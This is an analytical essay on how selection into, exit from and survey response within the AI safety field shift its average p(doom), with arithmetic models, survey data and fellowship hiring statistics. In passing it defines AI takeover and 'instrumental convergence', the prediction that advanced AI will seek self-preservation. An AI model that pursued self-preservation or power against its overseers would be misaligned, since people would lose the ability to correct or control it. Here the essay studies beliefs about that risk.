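# Selection, attrition and evaporative cooling in the AI safety field's risk beliefs

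## What p(doom) measures and how a field's average can shift

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or permanently disempower humanity. The phrase started as shorthand on internet forums and among AI researchers, and newspapers took it up in 2023. Published figures range from 0% to above 99%.

The AI safety field consists of the people whose main work is reducing severe risks from advanced AI, whether in research, policy or advocacy. They worry more than other AI researchers do, which may well be because they have studied the arguments longest and found them strong. The field's average p(doom) also depends on who joins, who stays and who answers surveys, even if every member weighs the evidence honestly. People who find the arguments weak rarely build a career on them, some of those who do build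 one later quit, and a survey includes only the people who answer it. A selection effect is a pattern that comes from how people got into a group, or into a sample of it.

### What people mean by "doom"

Extinction means that no humans are left, while disempowerment means that people survive but permanently lose their say over the future. "Loss of control" and "AI takeover" usually refer to the event that would bring about either outcome, in which AI systems end up with power that nobody meant to give them. Existential risk is a broader term. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it to include anything that would permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential, so a world of comfortable people who never again decide anything important could qualify. A disaster that killed a tenth of the world's population would not qualify if the survivors could rebuild. Grey and Segerie (2025) class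 that as a catastrophic risk in *The AI Risk Spectrum*.

Dates and conditions multiply the meanings. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, listed some of the things that people have in mind when they quote a number:

- AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years.
- AI kills everyone within 80 to 200 years.
- Everyone dies shortly after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can), given that someone does build it.
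- The same, but given superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

He added that there were about ten more. Dying within ten years is one way of dying within two hundred, so a consistent person cannot give the shorter period the higher number. Nor can they rate "extinction" as more probable than "extinction or disempowerment". The gap between two such estimates can still be enormous. One reader replied to King that somebody may give a low p(doom) before 2030 and a high one before 2100 if they expect today's language models to fall short of AGI and real AGI to be hard to control.

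The conditions attached to an estimate matter just as much. In small polls described in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, the research group AI Impacts asked people to suppose that humanity develops very advanced AI, then estimate the chance of extinction or substantial disempowerment. Someone who answers 40%, and who thinks such AI has a 50% chance of arriving this century, puts the risk by 2100 at no more than 20%. Other estimates use narrower conditions. A commenter under *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a LessWrong discussion of the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's objections to the term, considered the condition "if we build superintelligence soon with present techniques". He expected people to confuse answers to that question with forecasts of what will actually happen, when developers will be using other techniques.

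Differing definitions of doom can hide both agreement and disagreement. Another reader of King's essay imagined Alice, who says 90%, and Bob, who says 5%. Both think that permanent disempowerment is very likely and that mass killing is not. Alice counts disempowerment as doom and Bob doesn't, so they appear to disagree widely about the facts. *Taboo P(doom)*, another LessWrong discussion, describes the opposite error, in which two people share a p(doom) but one pictures humans "stripped for their atoms" and the other pictures a slow decline in which nobody dies.

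One person can give several p(doom) figures. Grey and Segerie list Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, at 46%, while Al-Sibai, in *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, reported him at 10–20%. Both statements date from the spring of 2023, and he had not changed his mind. The lower figure was for an AI takeover that leaves many or most humans dead. The 46% was for humanity irreversibly spoiling its future in any way, including permanent dictatorship, within ten years of building powerful AI. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped to invent modern neural networks, is on the same list at 10–20%. That figure allows for the views of colleagues who worry less; judging the arguments for himself, he puts it above 50%.

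These figures should not be combined into one average. Suppose ten people agree about everything, and each would say 5% for extinction and 30% for extinction or disempowerment. If five are asked the narrow question and five the broad one, their average "p(doom)" is 17.5%, which none of them would give as an answer to either question. If eight are asked the broad question the following year and two the narrow one, the average rises to 25%, even though the group has the same members with the same beliefs. Averages are comparable only when the outcome, the date and the condition are the same. Grey and Segerie warn of much of this next to their own list, which gives only names and percentages. The list fairly shows how far people differ, but it is not a basis for a mean.

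### Who belongs to the field

A field's average p(doom) also depends on who counts as a member. Suppose a researcher with a p(doom) of 80% has spent five years on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend, and then quits to campaign for a halt to AI development. Her move lowers the average if the field means technical researchers, but leaves it unchanged if the field means everyone whose main work is reducing severe AI risks. The broader definition is the more sensible default for questions about belief, since she still has the same reasons for worrying in her new job, though studies of research staff have good reasons to use the narrower one.

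If an engineer who trains models at an AI company and has never worked in safety resigns with a public warning, the resignation can't change the safety field's average unless the engineer's next job is in safety. In that case the field gains a worried member. Journalists may well describe the resignation as another departure from AI safety anyway.

Survey designers have to classify such borderline cases, usually without much discussion. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) had 111 AI experts classify themselves as academic researchers, industry engineers or researchers, AI safety researchers or professionals, or something else, so a professor who studies alignment had to pick one. Respondents also needed graduate coursework in machine learning or a year of professional experience with it, which excluded campaigners and policy analysts without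 that background. These are reasonable choices for a study of technical experts, but anyone who quotes the results as the views of "AI safety people" adopts them without saying so.

Defining "the field" as the people who take extinction from AI seriously would be useless, because its average p(doom) would be high by definition and anyone who stopped worrying would immediately drop out of the count. Defining it by occupation reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because beliefs influence people's choice of occupation.

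### Four ways to move an average

In a hypothetical field of ten people, five put p(doom) at 10% and five at 50% in answer to the same question, so the average is 30%. Four things can change the average measured by a survey of this field.

The field's average can change as people enter. A student who reads about AI risk and settles on 50% may take a job in safety, while a classmate who settles on 2% goes into medical imaging. Five entrants like the first student would raise the average to about 37%. Entry can also lower the average, because once safety jobs are well paid and respectable, they may attract people who like the technical problems and think the danger is modest. Five newcomers at 10% would bring the average down to about 23%.

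A field's average can shift when people leave. If two of the 10% group decide they could do more good elsewhere, the remaining eight average 35%, though no one who stayed has become more worried. When doubters leave first and the group becomes more extreme as a result, the pattern is called evaporative cooling. The average can also fall if the most worried members leave. If two of them lose hope in research and quit, it drops to 25%.

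People also change their minds, which is what most readers assume has happened when they hear that a field "has become more worried". *My AI Vibes are Shifting*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how the writer's p(doom) fell from 5% to 1%. One consideration was whether AI could keep growing on trend given the cost of chips and energy. A reader objected that the considerations listed did not obviously add up to a fivefold drop, which is a common problem with explanations of these numbers. In the field of ten, the average falls to 22% if two people move from 50% to 10%, and rises to 38% if two move the other way.

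Finally, the average can shift depending on who answers the survey. Suppose all ten people still work in the field and their opinions haven't changed, but two of the 10% group don't respond. The reported average is 35%, the same as if those two had left, so readers can't tell from the published average alone which happened. If two of the 50% group hadn't responded instead, the reported average would have been 25%.

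Field emailed 1,090 people for his survey, and 10% replied. Safety researchers made up 9.3% of those who gave a career, and most of them came from a single research fellowship, Cambridge ERA:AI. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they averaged 1.57 on the statement that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for industry. The difference is large, but the safety group probably had only seven people, since its averages on all nine statements are multiples of one seventh, rounded to two decimal places (1.57 is 11 divided by 7). The fellows had presumably begun to worry about AI before they applied to spend months on AI safety. It is unclear which way the 979 people who never replied would have shifted the other groups' averages, since worried academics and those sick of the subject both have a reason to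 fill in such a survey.

These processes can also offset one another in the average. Suppose two of the original 50% group fall to 10%, and five newcomers join at 50% in the same year. The average rises from 30% to just over 31%. A reporter would write that the field had become slightly more worried, even though everyone who changed their mind became less worried. With records of who joined, stayed and left, simple arithmetic can separate the effects of these processes. Without those records, the average alone can't show what caused the change.

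### Explaining a belief and refuting it

Even if selection accounted for most of the field's high average, that would not show that the average is too high.

Nearly all virologists believe that viruses cause disease, and nearly all astrologers believe that the stars shape character. Selection helps produce the agreement in both fields, because few people who reject the founding idea enrol. The virologists joined after grasping something true and the astrologers because they shared a mistake, but someone who knew only the two rates of agreement and that disbelievers stay away could not tell which group was right.

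*But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, which circulated among people who debate AI risk, makes the point more exactly. The case for an unusual claim is often a chain of steps, and at each step some listeners lose patience or find a flaw and leave. If there are six steps and 30% of the remaining audience leaves at each, about 118 of a thousand people reach the end, all of whom accept the whole chain. To them the critics look ignorant, since most critics left before step five. This happens "no matter whether the claim is true".

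A high average p(doom) among the people who stayed in the field is weak evidence in either direction. If a high average is about as likely when the field is right as when it is wrong, learning of it should barely change an outsider's estimate. That leaves outsiders with the arguments and their prior beliefs, and the average gives them no reason to lower their estimate. It would be more informative to know what share of all the capable, open-minded people who examine the case, including those who later leave the field, are convinced by it, and why the rest are not.

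How much selection matters depends on what else can correct a mistaken group. Weather forecasters select themselves too, but they find out within a day whether a forecast was right. *In group "consensus" could just be selection effects*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the concern that the arguments for AI risk are mostly qualitative, which is dangerous in combination with selection. The concern is fair because there is no record of past AI extinctions to check against, so an early error in the field could last a long time and an early insight would be hard to prove.

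Selection is also a different criticism from incentive-driven belief, where a person's estimate is off because holding it brings money, status or friends. A field could have a lot of either without the other. Both can also affect people who aren't worried about AI. Engineers who thought their work might kill everyone would have some reason not to take the job, so Field's industry respondents, who lean towards calling the risks overstated, are a selected group too.

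## How self-selection skews an expert group's average estimate

Suppose two surveys, a few years apart, ask everyone in the AI safety field the same question about p(doom). Stayers answer both, leavers quit in between and answer only the first, and entrants answer only the second. The change in the field's average is exactly the sum of one part from each group.

### Splitting a change in the average

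Let *l* be the leavers' share of the earlier field and *L* their average estimate. The stayers average *S*₁ in the earlier survey and *S*₂ in the later one. The earlier field's average is then (1 − *l*)*S*₁ + *lL*, which rearranges to *S*₁ + *l*(*L* − *S*₁). If entrants make up a share *e* of the later field and average *E*, the same steps give a later average of *S*₂ + *e*(*E* − *S*₂). Subtracting one from the other leaves

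$$\text{change in average} = (S_2 - S_1) + e\,(E - S_2) - l\,(L - S_1)$$

The first term is the change in the stayers' own estimates. The term for entrants is positive when they worry more than the stayers. The term for leavers is subtracted because the average rises when people who worry less than the stayers leave.

Suppose a field has 100 people whose risk estimates average 20%. Twenty people whose estimates average 5% leave, so the remaining 80 average 23.75%. Over the next few years, all 80 become less worried, and their average drops to 20.75%. Meanwhile, 50 people join whose estimates average 30%.

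| Group | People | Earlier average | Later average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayers | 80 | 23.75% | 20.75% |
| Leavers | 20 | 5% | not in the field |
| Entrants | 50 | not in the field | 30% |
| Whole field | 100, later 130 | 20% | 24.3% |

The researchers who stayed lower the average by 3 points. The entrants raise it by about 3.6 points and the departure of the 20 doubters raises it by 3.75, so the average rises by 4.3 points overall, even though every researcher who stayed became less worried.

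Economists use the same identity to study why a country's firms become more productive. Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes Productivity Decomposition with Entry and Exit*, separated the improvement of surviving firms from the effects of firms opening and closing. Their formula also has a term for survivors that gain or lose market share, but that term drops out here because each survey respondent counts once.

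When entrants are compared with the stayers, their part of the change is exactly how much lower the later average would be without them. If entrants and leavers are instead compared with the field's old average of 20%, the three parts in the example come to +3.8 for entrants, +3.0 for leavers and −2.5 for stayers. These still add up to 4.3, but the stayers' part no longer matches the 3 points they actually moved. Melitz and Polanec argue that methods that don't use stayers as the baseline mismeasure entry and exit. In their data on Slovenian manufacturing, the error came to as much as 10 percentage points of productivity growth over the five years from 1995 to 2000.

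*Ownership and Non-Neutral Technological Change* (2026), a study of Chinese state-owned firms, uses separate exit terms for firms that vanished from the data and firms that continued under private owners. A similar split would suit the AI safety field. Some people leave research for unrelated jobs, and others turn to campaigning, which a survey of researchers would miss. If ten people who took unrelated jobs had an average risk estimate of 5% and ten campaigners had an average of 42.5%, the twenty together would average 23.75%, the same as the stayers. A single exit term would be zero, although two groups with very different estimates had left.

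The identity is an accounting formula, so it can't show why any of the numbers changed. The entrants might average 30% because alarming evidence appeared and persuaded outsiders, who then changed careers. The entry term would then reflect the effect of that evidence, and calling it "bias" would be a mistake. Using the identity also requires the same people's answers at both dates, and the leavers' answers from before they left. Surveys that draw a new anonymous sample each time provide neither, and even surveys that follow individuals need statistical corrections for people who stop replying.

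### A minimum level of worry for joining

The identity takes the entrants' 30% as given. A simple model of who joins can show how such a number arises when people outside the field are much less worried.

The model works in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). An estimate of 50% has log-odds of 0, 10% has about −2.2 and 5% has about −2.94. The scale has no floor or ceiling, and a move from 1% to 10% is about as large on it as a move from 10% to 55%. This fits the way people argue about p(doom), where a gap between 1% and 10% is a serious disagreement and a gap between 41% and 50% is a minor one.

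In a hypothetical large pool of people with the skills to work in AI safety, the median risk estimate is 5%. The log-odds of their estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5, so about two thirds of the estimates lie between 1% and 19%. Everyone whose estimate exceeds 10% joins the field, and nobody else does. That threshold is about half a standard deviation above the pool's median, so about 31% of people join. Their median estimate is about 19%, nearly four times the pool's, even though nobody has reasoned badly or changed their mind.

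These numbers are hypothetical, but a real pool may look similar. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. According to Field's summary, roughly 40% of them saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes.

The joiners also agree with each other much more than the pool does. Because the bar excludes everyone below it, the standard deviation falls from 1.5 to about 0.78. The agreement that an outsider might take as a sign of specialists' knowledge is therefore partly an effect of the bar.

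Lowering the bar brings in people with lower risk estimates. If safety jobs became attractive enough that anyone with an estimate above 2% would take one, 74% of the pool would join, and their median estimate would be about 8%. Excluding the people with the highest estimates changes the median much less. If everyone above 50% thought research was hopeless and stayed away, while the 10% bar still applied, the joiners' median would fall only from about 19% to about 18%, because few people in the pool are above 50%.

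### Joining as a matter of degree

No real field has a fixed level of worry above which people join and below which they don't. Someone who puts the risk at 4% may join because she likes the mathematics, and someone at 60% may stay in a good finance job because he has a mortgage. A more realistic model has the chance of joining rise smoothly with worry. If *x* is the log-odds of a person's risk estimate, the chance is proportional to exp(*bx*), where *b* measures how strongly worry draws people in. When *b* is zero, worry makes no difference.

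The bell curve for the pool, with mean *μ* and variance *σ*² (the square of the standard deviation), is proportional to exp(−(*x* − *μ*)²/2*σ*²). Multiplying it by exp(*bx*) gives the distribution of people who join. Completing the square in the exponent shows that the product is another bell curve with the same width and a new centre:

$$\mu_{\text{joiners}} = \mu + b\,\sigma^2$$

The mean, in log-odds, shifts by *b* times the variance. At *b* = 0.5, a mild preference, someone at 10% is about 1.45 times as likely to join as someone at 5%, and someone at 50% is about 4.4 times as likely. The variance in the example is 2.25, so the mean rises by 1.125 and the median goes from 5% to about 14%. With *b* = 1, the median would be 33%. If the field puts worried people off, *b* is negative, and at *b* = −0.2 the median falls to about 3%.

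The variance matters as much as the preference. If the pool's standard deviation were 0.5 instead of 1.5, *b* = 0.5 would move the median only from 5% to 5.6%. This kind of selection has little effect when people start with similar estimates, as structural engineers presumably do about whether a given bridge will stand. Estimates of AI risk run from nearly 0% to nearly 100%, so even a weak preference can move the median a lot.

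The effects of successive filters add up. People might read a book about AI risk, apply for a fellowship and then accept a job. Suppose that at each stage someone whose estimate is 50% is only about twice as likely to continue as someone whose estimate is 5% (a *b* of 0.25). No stage would look like much of an ideological test to the people running it, but together the three raise the median estimate from 5% to about 22%.

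The formula is an approximation that works when a small field draws on a large pool. It cannot hold exactly, because exp(*bx*) grows without limit and a chance cannot exceed 100%. It predicts that the joiners' estimates are as spread out as the pool's, whereas a hard minimum would make them less spread out. A survey that asked joiners and the pool the same question could check which prediction is closer to the truth.

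### When the estimates contain error

So far, we have taken a person's 30% risk estimate at face value. Some of that 30% may be error, and people whose errors push their estimates up are more likely to join the field.

Auctions have the same problem. When several oil companies bid for a drilling site, each estimates how much oil lies under it. Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest bidder has usually guessed too high. Economists call this the winner's curse.

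In a field, each person's log-odds can be modeled as the estimate their evidence would justify plus some error, such as from a misread argument or a gloomy temperament. The justified estimates vary because people know different things. If the two parts follow bell curves and are independent, the errors average out to zero across the pool, and error makes up half of the pool's variance, then we should expect half of anyone's distance from the pool's average to be error.

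The people who cleared the 10% bar have average log-odds of about −1.23, which converts to 22.5%. (This is a little above their median of 19% because a few of them are very worried.) Their average log-odds are 1.71 above the pool's centre. If the assumptions hold, their combined evidence supports only half that shift, about 0.85, which gives an estimate of about 11%.

The same correction applies to people who stay away because their estimates fall below the bar. Their estimates average about 2.4%, but half of the distance from the centre should be error, so their evidence supports about 3.5%. Similarly, if an AI company attracted engineers who think the technology is safe, their average estimate would be lower than their evidence supports.

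The size of the correction depends on how much of the spread is error, which is hard to measure. If a quarter of the variance is error, the joiners' 22.5% should come down to about 16%. If three quarters is error, it should come down to about 7.5%. Asking the same people again a month later would show how much their answers vary, but it would not detect mistakes they make both times.

The correction also relies on the pool being right on average, which fails if its members share a mistake. Suppose people outside the field have hardly thought about AI risk and tend to give a low number by default, so the pool's median is 5% when the evidence would justify 10%. Halving the joiners' distance from the pool's median as before, but starting from 10%, gives about 21%, which is close to the joiners' own estimate.

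People who join may be better informed than the rest of the pool as well as more worried. Someone who has spent two years reading about alignment has probably corrected her worst mistakes. If only a fifth of the gap between the joiners' average and the pool's 5% were error, the corrected figure would be about 17%. Studying the subject may also have raised the joiners' estimates. In that case, the pool's 5% comes largely from people who haven't studied it, and a correction would replace informed views with uninformed ones. This is a good objection, but newcomers to AI safety mostly read material by people who are already worried, so persuasion may account for some of the increase.

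AI Impacts tried to correct for self-selection on a related question, the date by which AI will match humans. *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who expect AI soon, whom it calls "optimistic", are more likely to enter AI research, especially research aimed at AGI. It points to a large gap between the dates that AI researchers and AGI researchers gave, and concludes that their published predictions were probably too early "by roughly decades". But the gap would also exist if the AGI researchers understood the prospects better. The wider profession's forecasts have since moved earlier, towards the AGI researchers' dates, so a correction of decades now looks much too large. The reasoning about who enters the field may still have been sound, but it could show only which way the forecasts would lean, because the size of the error depended on facts about AI.

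### People who stop listening

People also self-select while hearing the case, before they choose a career. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* quotes the economist Philip Trammell's argument about listeners who drop out step by step. In his version, a believer answers the remaining listeners' objections after each round. How convincing a round seems depends on its real strength plus random error, which is as likely to make it seem stronger as weaker.

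Suppose the case has ten steps, 80% of listeners accept each one, and those who reject a step stop listening. Of a thousand people who start, about 134 hear the tenth step and 107 accept it, so about 11% of those who start accept the whole case. That figure is the share of people persuaded, not the probability that the case is sound. But if the 107 believers consider only people who have heard the whole case, they find that 80% accept it.

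Individual critics look even worse to believers. One left at step three and another at step seven, and in each case 80% of the people who considered that step accepted it. Trammell argues that every sceptic has a reason that seems wrong to nearly everyone who knows the reply to it. Believers can therefore rebut each critic without noticing that nine in ten people who heard the argument dropped out at some step.

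The calculation assumes that people accept or reject each step independently, which is unlikely. In Field's survey, people who thought that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that the risks were overstated and that humans could always switch off a misbehaving system. He describes the respondents as falling into two camps, who see AI as a "controllable tool" or an "uncontrollable agent". *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests a trait that could produce such camps, which is conservatism about what counts as evidence. Many machine-learning researchers have this trait, and the more conservative someone is, the harder it is to make a case for literal extinction to them. Such a person would hesitate to accept several steps for the same reason.

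Suppose instead that half of the thousand accept each step with a probability of 95% and the other half with a probability of 65%, so that 80% still accept the first step. About 306 people now accept the whole case, nearly three times as many as before. Agreement among those who hear the last step rises from 80% to 94%, and 315 of the roughly 325 who get that far come from the more receptive half. Allowing for people's general leanings weakens one part of Trammell's argument, because fewer people drop out. It strengthens another, because the remaining audience is more uniform and more likely to mistake its own leanings for the strength of the evidence. The receptive half might be credulous, or they might be better at following an argument beyond what anyone has yet observed.

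One commenter, Charlie Steiner, doubted that people hear arguments one at a time and leave at the one that annoys them. He suggested that they take in all the arguments at different rates and lose patience with the whole thing, but he didn't think this changed the outcome much.

The main objection to Trammell's conclusion is that dropouts may simply lack knowledge. He expects that most members of a random sample, if required to hear the whole case, would remain unconvinced. This holds when every step of the case is necessary, because someone who rejects step three has rejected the conclusion whatever comes afterwards. But he describes a believer answering objections. A person who leaves after round two may have an objection that round three answers well, and would have accepted the case had she stayed. Students who drop physics after a month believe in quantum mechanics less firmly than those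 who finish the degree, but nobody counts this against quantum mechanics. If half of the 893 dropouts in the ten-step example would have accepted the case after hearing everything, about 55% of the thousand would accept it instead of 11%, yet the group would look the same to its members.

Believers can get some evidence about this by reading the critics. Another commenter, Raemon, reported that doing so was part of what persuaded him over about four years. He had worried that clever arguments might convince him of something false, but the published replies, including the economist Robin Hanson's, didn't seem to him to address the main points. Reading the critics is a sensible test, and much better than counting how many people hold each view. But Raemon was himself a reader who had stayed, and readers who share the group's assumptions may think that critics who reject those assumptions have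 missed the point.

### What the least worried experts knew

Field's survey of 111 AI experts provides data on the link between knowledge and worry. Most of the people he invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He asked respondents how well they knew four ideas from AI safety. One was "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to seek things like self-preservation whatever their final goals are. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. (The paper's abstract says that 21% "had heard of" the idea, which understates how many had.) For "scalable oversight", methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, the figures were 23% and 58%.

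Respondents who knew less about AI safety concepts tended to worry less about AI risk. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a modest negative correlation (−0.23) with agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers.

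Some of the pattern comes from safety researchers being in the sample. There were probably seven, and they averaged 1.29 on the statement about turning AIs off, where 1 means strong disagreement. Seven answers that average 1.29 add up to 9, so none of the seven can have chosen "agree". The group familiar with scalable oversight would have had only 20 to 26 members, three or four of whom agreed. If all seven safety researchers were in it, just over a fifth of the rest agreed. That is still well below 41%, but the gap is narrower than it first appears and depends on the answers of a few people.

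Field thinks that scepticism "may stem more from unfamiliarity with alignment literature than fundamental disagreement with its premises". On that reading, the sceptics are Trammell's dropouts who would have been persuaded if they had stayed. But the same numbers also fit the opposite explanation, that worry leads people to learn the literature. People who found the opening arguments alarming had a reason to keep reading until they met the term "instrumental convergence", and people who found them silly did not. The terms also belong to a particular community, so knowing them partly reflects how much time someone has spent among people who are worried about AI. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less than the rest about ordinary technical subjects such as machine learning and engineering, so a sceptic could use Field's reasoning to attribute concern to unfamiliarity with those subjects.

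Part of the survey resembles Trammell's imagined test of making people hear the arguments. Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four passages. Three warned about advanced technology: an excerpt from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and part of *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, for comparison, was a *WIRED* article about AI that did not discuss extinction. Respondents rated the same nine statements before and after reading. Worry rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the passages did not differ significantly in their effects.

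Random assignment is the right way to separate the two interpretations because it stops people from choosing what they learn, but this trial was too small to do so. Participants read for less than five minutes, whereas safety researchers spend months on the literature. Only 87 people continued into the final third of the survey, which would be about 22 per passage if they divided evenly. The 24 people who dropped out are a separate problem, because they left at or before the stage that introduced the arguments, and their reasons are unknown.

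### Which arguments people find and repeat

Self-selection also affects which arguments people hear, because if critics leave early, the later steps of a case get less criticism. In the ten-step example, a thousand people consider the first step and 134 consider the tenth, so if one in a hundred writes a rebuttal, the first step gets about ten rebuttals and the tenth gets about one. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* quotes the writer known as 1a3orn, who concluded that a weak early step could help a set of beliefs survive by driving off the people most likely to find fault with the rest. He compared this with email fraud, where an implausible story saves the fraudster time by putting off everybody except the gullible. In the example, if only 40% of people accepted the first step, 67 instead of 134 would reach the tenth.

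1a3orn added that the effect needs no bad intentions, since belief systems of this shape would outlast others anyway. His argument is limited because a movement that wants recruits loses many of them through a weak opening, which gives it a strong reason to fix the opening. People who left AI safety can also still publish criticism, and many have.

Selection also affects which forecasts get published. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes a hypothetical in which ten people write books about the year 2050, each expecting advanced AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 mention it because it belongs in their story, and the others leave it out. Someone who collects predictions from the books finds only the early ones, even though no writer has exaggerated.

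Something similar can happen with the question of whether alignment will be hard. People who expect it to be hard become alignment researchers and look for ways it could fail, while few people have the job of looking for reasons it will turn out fine. After ten years, far more will have been written about possible failures than about reasons for reassurance. This imbalance doesn't show that the failures are unlikely, since there are also many more good arguments that the Earth is round than that it is flat. But the amount written on each side is poor evidence of how hard alignment will be, and a newcomer who reads everything available has read a sample shaped by other people's expectations. This also affects the correction for error, which assumed that errors cancel out across the pool, because errors that come from a shared reading list do not cancel.

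Some arguments for high risk never circulate. A researcher who noticed a cheap way to build a dangerous system would have good reason to keep quiet, though the discovery might be the best argument available for a high p(doom). This silence makes the public case for high risk look weaker than it is, and outsiders can't judge by how much.

Some researchers get more public attention than others, so the market-share term that dropped out of the accounting identity matters again for the estimates the public hears. Suppose nine researchers put p(doom) at 10% and one puts it at 90%. Their average is 18%. If the tenth gives half of the interviews, the average across interviews is 50%, and it can rise further without any change in the field's membership or in anyone's opinion.

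## Recruitment and hiring as filters on who enters AI safety

A typical route into AI safety starts with a university group, a book or an online forum. It continues through an introductory course, a conference or workshop, a research fellowship and sometimes a grant, and ends with a job. People drop out at every stage, and fellowships and employers also reject most applicants. People with low risk estimates may be more likely to drop out or be rejected. Nobody seems to have recorded p(doom) along the whole route, though, so most of the evidence concerns traits that probably correlate with it, such as motivation and familiarity with the field.

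### First contact

In 2023 Coefficient Giving, a funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. With no list to choose from, 25% put a university group among their top four influences, and 20% named 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good. Conferences run by effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, came up in 12% of answers, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing in 11%.

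The funder found many of these respondents through organizations that recruit people into the field, as one of its grantmakers acknowledges in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. An earlier survey of about 200 people, which Open Philanthropy ran in 2020, was by invitation only. Neither survey could measure how many students went to the same groups, heard the same arguments and chose other careers.

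University groups don't ask newcomers for a risk estimate, and people with low estimates do enter the field. The grantmaker's essay includes accounts from people who now work in it. Neel Nanda, who does safety research at Google DeepMind, remembers thinking of AI safety as "kind of weird and vague" and nearly took a job in finance. Catherine Brewer, now a grantmaker in AI governance, became interested in AI safety after arguing about it with friends in Oxford's effective altruism group. Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research, a safety organization, thought as a child that superintelligence would be frightening but expected it to arrive after his lifetime.

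Selection and persuasion both seem to have played a part in Kaufman's case. Nanda and Brewer apparently arrived less worried and became more worried among people who already were. A student who kept disagreeing would have had less reason to return each week. The grantmaker chose these accounts as examples of successful recruitment, so they can't show how often recruitment succeeded.

### Courses and workshops

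BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs introductory courses, reports in *Technical AI Safety* that it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022, and that hundreds of them now work on making AI go well. Most people who take a course therefore don't end up in the field. The AGI strategy course is free and open to sceptics, but it takes 30 hours, which presumably favours people who already think the risk might be real.

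Finishing a course helps with later applications. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports a survey of 38 leaders of AI safety organizations, several of whom said that a BlueDot course or a fellowship could give a talented applicant enough background for jobs outside technical research. Intensive training camps also look for earlier involvement in the field. ML4Good (2026), which runs camps of about 20 people, wanted applicants who were "motivated about making an impact in AI Safety" and had done something like a course or a university group.

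Entry to small workshops often depends on personal contacts. Gabriel Wu, who now works on alignment at OpenAI, credits students in Harvard's AI safety group who "made sure to bump me to apply to things". The organizers were looking for promising people and may have been quicker to notice those who shared their concerns than those who kept raising objections. This bias would be hard to detect because nobody keeps a list of people who were never invited.

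### Fellowships

Fellowships are the first stage with good data. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) places about 120 people per round with mentors from AI companies and safety organizations. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows that 2,203 people applied for summer 2026 and 126 (5.7%) received offers. An automated first screen passed 90% of applicants, and the second stage cut the pool to 804. For the largest track, the second stage scored applicants 50% on research skill, 35% on technical skill and 15% on soft skills. Mentors ranked 189 of the 804 as people they would take.

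MATS also asked applicants for their beliefs about risk, which that score doesn't include. Applicants put a set of AI risks in order, and MATS scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference order. This was one of its checks on whether people wanted to work on safety "for the right reasons". According to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, an unsigned analysis of the applications, mentors ranked 15.1% of applicants who scored in the top fifth and 3.8% of those who scored in the bottom fifth. These figures imply that the average score was about 69 among all applicants and about 77 among those mentors ranked.

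This doesn't show that mentors rejected people for worrying too little. The score measures agreement about which risks matter most, and a well-read applicant with a p(doom) of 1% could put them in the expected order. Applicants who know the field's priorities probably also have more research experience. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* checked for this among 791 main-track applicants who had reached the mentors. Given one applicant whom mentors ranked and one whom they didn't, the skill score identified the ranked one about 68% of the time. Adding the risk-ranking score raised this to about 70%, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

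If skilled applicants tend to share the field's priorities, for whatever reason, choosing purely on skill will still produce a group that shares them more, on average, than the applicants did. In the earlier hypothetical pool, with a median p(doom) of 5%, an equally large shift, relative to the pool's spread, would raise the median to about 9%. The link between this score and p(doom) is unknown, so the true effect could be much smaller or absent.

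Applicants with contacts in the field are also more likely to succeed. According to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, mentors ranked 19.6% of the 250 applicants who had a referee from an AI safety organization, compared with 7.2% of everyone else. Those 250 made up 11% of applicants and 26% of those ranked. The comparison exaggerates the value of such a referee, since the other group includes 412 people with no recorded referee, of whom mentors ranked only three. But applicants with a referee in the field have usually worked in it before, so a newcomer with doubts and no contacts starts at a disadvantage whatever mentors think of the doubts.

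### What fellows say about their motives

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of these, 78% were working on alignment and only one person was working on making AI more capable. That number could be low because of who applies, because the programme influenced them, or because alumni who had gone to build more powerful models were reluctant to fill in the survey.

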